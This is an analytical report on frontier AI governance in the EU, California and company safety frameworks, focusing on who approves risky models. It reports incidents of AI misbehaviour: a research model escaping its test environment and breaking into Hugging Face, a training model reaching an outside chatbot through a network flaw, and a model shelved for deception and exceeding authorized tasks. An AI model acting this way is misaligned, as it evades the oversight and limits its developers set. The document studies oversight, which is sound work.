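California's SB 53 leaves even more to the company. A developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes its internal governance practices and how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The law does not require a risk executive, an audit team or a board committee, but employees must be able to report dangers anonymously, and the company must generally share those reports with its officers and directors every quarter. One document can serve both regimes, and METR's *Example Safety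 and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organization that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the EU chapter and secondarily on SB 53.

### Who signed, and what signing does

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code at the start of August 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the law's requirements on transparency and copyright.

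Five of the twelve companies in SaferAI's ratings are not on the Code's list of signatories: Meta, G42, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver. The systemic-risk rules may not apply to all five. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act apply to every provider of a model with systemic risk. Signatories gain a recognized way to show compliance, which the European Commission says involves less work and more legal certainty than other methods. In *GPAI Code of Practice*, Muller and Teilhard De Chardin expect that signatories may also face fewer audits and easier requests for information.

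*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that only the EU's harmonized standards, not the Code, create a legal presumption of conformity. A company could therefore, in principle, follow the Code exactly and still break the law.

The Code still affects companies that refuse to sign it. According to GovAI, it informs how the Commission judges the alternative methods these companies use. Meta, which refused to sign, still has to convince the AI Office that its methods are adequate, and the office will judge them with the Code in mind.

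### Enforcement in late 2026

The obligations have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself and request corrective measures. It can also restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

An amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed other parts of the Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that rules for certain high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2028. Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began on schedule.

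On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had recently happened, where they affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter that Uuk summarizes called on EU leaders to follow such requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

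The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In a statement that accompanied the Code, the chairs and vice-chairs had backed a call for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). With a small staff, the AI Office will have to accept much of what companies report without checking it.

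### Companies decide what is acceptable

The main objection to the Code is that companies set their own limits and judge their own compliance, which Khlaaf and West said of AI companies in general. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules against definitions it has little power over. Companies choose what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

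The Code already gives the AI Office some of this information by requiring companies to justify their tiers and safety margins. The public gets much less, because companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risk.

The Code only partly prevents companies from relaxing their level of acceptable risk as a launch approaches. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, accepts that companies choose this level themselves, but argues that having to set it in advance stops them from doing so. A company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, but may update it later if it records how and why and keeps the framework at the state of the art. It could therefore still loosen a tier in the last days before a launch, but the AI Office would have to receive the update within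 five business days.

Until regulators set a common limit, the AI Office can challenge a company's justification but has no official figure to hold it to.

The other objection is that the duties are too heavy. Kaplan said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Code does go into more detail than the Act, which does not mention risk committees or chief risk officers, but a company may comply with the Act in another way.

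The chairs reply to concerns about the burden that they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. Smaller companies may submit less detailed reports, and no provider has to repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. But under the Act, any model above a compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. Otherwise, the duties will apply to many companies for which the chairs did not design them.

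### Which elements the Code contains

| Element of the military model | In the EU Code |
| --- | --- |
| Severity scale | Partly: companies must estimate severity, but on scales of their own |
| Probability scale | Partly: companies must estimate probability, in words or numbers |
| Fixed matrix | Optional: a matrix is one permitted format, and each company sets its own tiers |
| Named authority that rises with risk | Missing: four assigned responsibilities, none of which moves to a more senior body as risk rises |
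| Acceptance before people are exposed | Mostly present: a finding of acceptable risk before release and before further development or use, but no named signatory |
| Record of initial and residual risk | Present: the report to the AI Office compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities |
| Concurrence by the users' representative | Missing |

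The Code requires companies to describe whether, and by what process, governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed. This is the closest it comes to requiring their concurrence, and a company can comply by stating that outsiders have no influence.

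## Who decides in the companies' own frameworks

The EU's Code of Practice lets each company choose in its own framework who approves a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks. All twelve include some form of accountability, but only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI set conditions for halting both release and development. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions only for halting release, Magic and NVIDIA only for halting development, and Cohere set conditions for neither.

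A halting condition works only if someone has the job of deciding that a model has met it.

### OpenAI sends every level to the same desk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by automating cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. An earlier version also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI dropped because it did not use them in practice.

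A model that might reach one of these levels goes through six steps:

1. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, so that refusals do not hide its abilities. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper tests.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report, which includes an assessment of the residual risk.
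4. The group recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards.
5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The fifth step is the closest any AI company comes to the military's signature. It is also clearer than OpenAI's 2022 rule for Codex, which left some risks to an unspecified "upper management". But High and Critical models go to the same decision maker. The levels differ in their safeguards, which a High model needs before release and a Critical model also needs during development. OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

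OpenAI uses the same decision maker for every risk level, so nobody there can get an easier one by calling a Critical model High, the way a military engineer can by rating a hazard 1E instead of 1D. The chief executive's power to delegate weakens this protection, because the person who accepts the risk of a Critical model could be more junior than the one who accepted the risk of a High model.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions do not include board approval.

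In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under EU and Californian law. It has three tiers. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical. The new document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it now estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It has not yet set tiers for harmful manipulation.

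If the residual risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for further development, internal use or release. OpenAI refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves it, but the new document adds an overseer, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company that provides OpenAI's models in the EU.

### What happened when a model reached the top level

OpenAI had expected to update its framework again before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model because of its hacking abilities.

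The slowdown had begun by then. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's growing concern to early evidence about Astra and to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and put its largest training run on hold.

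These events show that a higher risk level can change what a company does without changing who decides. They also show why the military insists on a fixed matrix. OpenAI had to define the safeguards for a Critical model while deciding whether it had one, when the pressure to define them leniently is strongest.

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a different gap in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which applies mainly to models that the company plans to deploy. In July, a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release escaped its isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was not monitoring the model, because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The military's rule on accepting risks before a test might not have helped either, because it covers only known hazards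 and OpenAI had not recognized this one.

### Reviews between stages

OpenAI addressed part of this gap in November with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 described the document in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections |
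| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | In isolated environments without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | In employees' daily work, with access to the internet, Slack and the company's code | The model's own alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Among customers and the public | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse after release |

The review before internal deployment is the more important addition. OpenAI describes letting staff use a model as a major change in risk, because the model can then act directly on the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Beforehand, staff test whether the model tries to get around security limits and how easily they can monitor it.

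The board committee oversees decisions at each stage. The Safety Advisory Group may also check them but is not required to, so a review could end with the team that wants to use the model.

OpenAI also wants a written argument for safety before frontier reinforcement learning continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the company is still working on a framework for them. A safety case could become the document that an executive signs. For now, the company that makes the argument also chooses the standard it has to meet, a weakness that Khlaaf and West identified in AI companies' safety cases.

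### Who can order a halt

OpenAI's Control Room, a central system, can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if researchers did not build a stop function into their programs. If the Control Room fails, the models' output also stops.

The 35 seconds begin when the order arrives, but deciding to give it can take much longer, as an incident on 20 September showed. A model in training exploited a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

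OpenAI has since automated one such decision. If its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job and alerts the security team. This reverses the order of an escalation tier, because work stops first and people then have to justify restarting it. Automatic halts suit events that a computer can recognize, but a disputed test result still requires someone with the authority to stop the work.

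### The release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

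Neither problem is one of the three abilities that have High and Critical levels. The Preparedness Framework addresses alignment through safeguards. Once a model is High or Critical in any category, OpenAI requires a report on the safeguards against misalignment. A new model can therefore have the same level as its predecessor and still be unfit for release because, in military terms, the probability has risen while the severity has stayed the same.

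The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned launch for safety reasons, but weaker evidence that the framework forced it to. Leadership may reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so a different chief executive could have received the same test results and released the model, unless the board intervened.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar structure, with two named decision makers instead of one. Staff compared a model with capability thresholds, and crossing a threshold required stronger safeguards. One threshold, for example, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher one was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state program.

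At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision together at every level. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. As at OpenAI, a higher level changed the safeguards but not the decision makers.

Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause in two steps. In 2023 it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. By March 2025 it had dropped that promise, as Collman, Rogero and Brewer pointed out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, but it was still committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause as well.

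Like the military matrix, the policy now has no level of risk that rules out going ahead, but Anthropic does not need the consent of a users' representative.

When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic argued that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed. It said its guardrails prevent the kinds of misbehavior that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If the guardrails work as described, the lost promise matters less. Outsiders would need good evidence that they do, and an evaluator soon examined some of that evidence.

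### What a "low" rating decided

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models, and it judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR reviewed that claim in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of their training or the safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

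METR's reason for agreeing matters more than its agreement, because a "low" rating that depends on limited ability will become outdated as models improve, as OpenAI's 2022 score for Codex's help with weapons did. A company whose methods might miss a higher risk may not notice when this happens.

The rating covers Anthropic's models at a point in time, so it was used more to justify continuing as before than to approve a particular launch. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision under the earlier policy, probably accepted the risk. A worse rating could hardly have gone to anyone more senior in management. It could have gone to the board or the Trust, but no rule required that, whereas a military program would have had a rule sending it to a higher authority.

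The Trust has gained some influence over the evidence. Since April 2026 it can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers it selects. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. The approval requirement makes it harder for the company to choose a lenient reviewer, but none of these changes lets the Trust refuse a release.

### Google DeepMind and xAI name fewer people

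Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels, points at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.0 of its framework, which METR compared, has separate sets of levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. One level comes close to a limit on expected harm, because a model reaches it by giving attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

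Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model that had reached one of these levels could go on general release only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" had found its safety case adequate. The framework did not specify which body that was, so outsiders could not tell whether the company would send its most dangerous models to a more senior body than the rest or send all of them to the same committee. The company later changed the phrase to "appropriate governance function", which lowered its score in SaferAI's ratings and made the decision maker no clearer.

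xAI goes further than Google DeepMind in one respect, because its framework provides for risk owners in areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A risk owner is responsible for reducing a risk, much like a military program manager. But xAI does not limit which risks an owner may accept, so naming owners settles who does the work without settling who may decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

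| Company | Levels | Who recommends | Who decides | What reaches the board | Effect of a higher level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | High and Critical; Tiers 1 to 3 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | A committee oversees decisions, and the board can reverse them | Stronger and earlier safeguards |
| Anthropic (policy until February 2026) | Capability thresholds, each with required safeguards | Staff who write the capability and safeguard reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decisions and reports, which also go to the Trust | Stronger safeguards |
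| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Not named | An "appropriate" governance body | No committee with this task | Stronger safeguards |
| xAI | Limits on test scores | Not named | Not named | No reporting rule | No tiers of decision maker |

Amazon's rule for reporting critical results is the closest thing to an escalation tier at any of the twelve companies, but it specifies only who must be told, which is half of what the military rule does.

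### Can anyone inside object?

If one person decides at every level, the main check is other people's ability to find out and object. Any OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, and may report a suspected breach of the framework. Staff can also propose disclosing a safety incident, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree about publishing it.

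OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in October 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they then sent to the company's oversight bodies, they wrote that they had acted within their jobs and the norms of the time, and that they feared the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said that it fired them for a "breach of trust" after finding that they had broken policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

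The people who assess the models may also have lost some standing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*). An assessment team inside a product or research division would have the same conflict of interest as the military's lead systems engineer.

OpenAI has also brought in outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They can challenge a score with evidence that an outside reviewer would never see, as a second line of defense should. Their role is limited to evaluation, and OpenAI still makes the decision.

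The board committee's new member, Paul Christiano, is an alignment researcher, so he has the knowledge to challenge executives. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But the committee's role is oversight, and OpenAI can start selling a model without its vote.

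### Unwarranted confidence or reasonable flexibility

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that the problem starts before anyone makes a decision, because the companies wrote their frameworks as if they understood the risks much better than they did. Their critique examines five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, published it as the view of its three authors.

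In their clearest example, a company promises safeguards for models that "reach" a dangerous level, which can only mean models it believes have reached that level. Tests show the least a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities and the model may hide them. A framework that treats a passed test as proof of safety therefore makes no provision for a dangerous model that passes.

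Collman and colleagues also object that the companies list the dangers they can foresee without estimating the total risk. Anthropic, for example, committed to showing that it had overlooked no substantial threat, but left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. They contrast this with the petroleum industry, which documents previously unknown risks, each with either a plan to reduce it or explicit sign-off by management. They want companies to state how much residual risk they accept and to put numbers on their uncertainty, even if the numbers are guesses.

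Some of the frameworks have since changed. OpenAI now treats test results as a lower bound, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Its 2026 document includes estimates of probability. But the July break-in closely fits the critics' argument, because OpenAI left a model unmonitored after underestimating its abilities. METR raises the same objection to a newer report when it doubts that Anthropic would detect a higher risk.

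The companies defend flexible judgment by arguing that the science is too young for rigid rules. Microsoft rates abilities as low, medium, high or critical, and writes in its framework that verbal thresholds offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while understanding of the risks is still developing. OpenAI similarly bases its findings on all the available evidence, including how reliable each test is. Judgment can also be stricter than a rule. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although no published score required it to, and a company that only checked fixed thresholds might have released the model.

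The case is convincing when applied to scoring risks. A fixed score on a test that soon becomes obsolete would give false comfort, and a made-up probability would be little better. But the case does not justify being vague about who decides, because a company can specify who signs off without having good forecasts. Uncertainty is a reason for firmer escalation rules, such as requiring assessors who cannot tell whether a risk is High or Critical to send it to whoever handles Critical risks.

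### The seven elements, company by company

| Element of the military model | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity scale | Partly: estimates severity, without ranks | Missing: thresholds rank abilities | Missing: levels rank abilities | Missing: no ranks of harm |
| Probability scale | Partly: estimates probability, without ranks | Partly: overall risk in words such as "low" | Partly: expected harm in at least one definition | Missing: test scores instead |
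| Fixed matrix | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Named authority that rises with risk | Partly: named, but the same at every level | Partly: two named offices, the same at every level | Missing: an unnamed body | Missing: risk owners without limits on what they may accept |
| Acceptance before people are exposed | Mostly present: decision before release, review before staff use | Partly: decision before release under the earlier policy | Partly: approval of a safety case before general release | Partly: conditions for halting release, with no named signer |
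| Record of initial and residual risk | Present: reports on abilities and on safeguards | Mostly present: capability and safeguard reports, and now Risk Reports | Partly: safety cases | Partly: test results |
| Concurrence by the users' representative | Missing | Missing; the Trust approves outside reviewers, not releases | Missing | Missing |

OpenAI could turn its existing bodies into escalation tiers by adding one sentence to its framework that requires the Safety and Security Committee to approve any Critical model before staff use it. OpenAI has already defined the Critical level and already has a review between research and staff use, when the committee could make its decision. Anthropic could give its Trust the same power. Neither change would require better forecasts of catastrophe, and each would let someone outside management stop a model that the chief executive wants to use.
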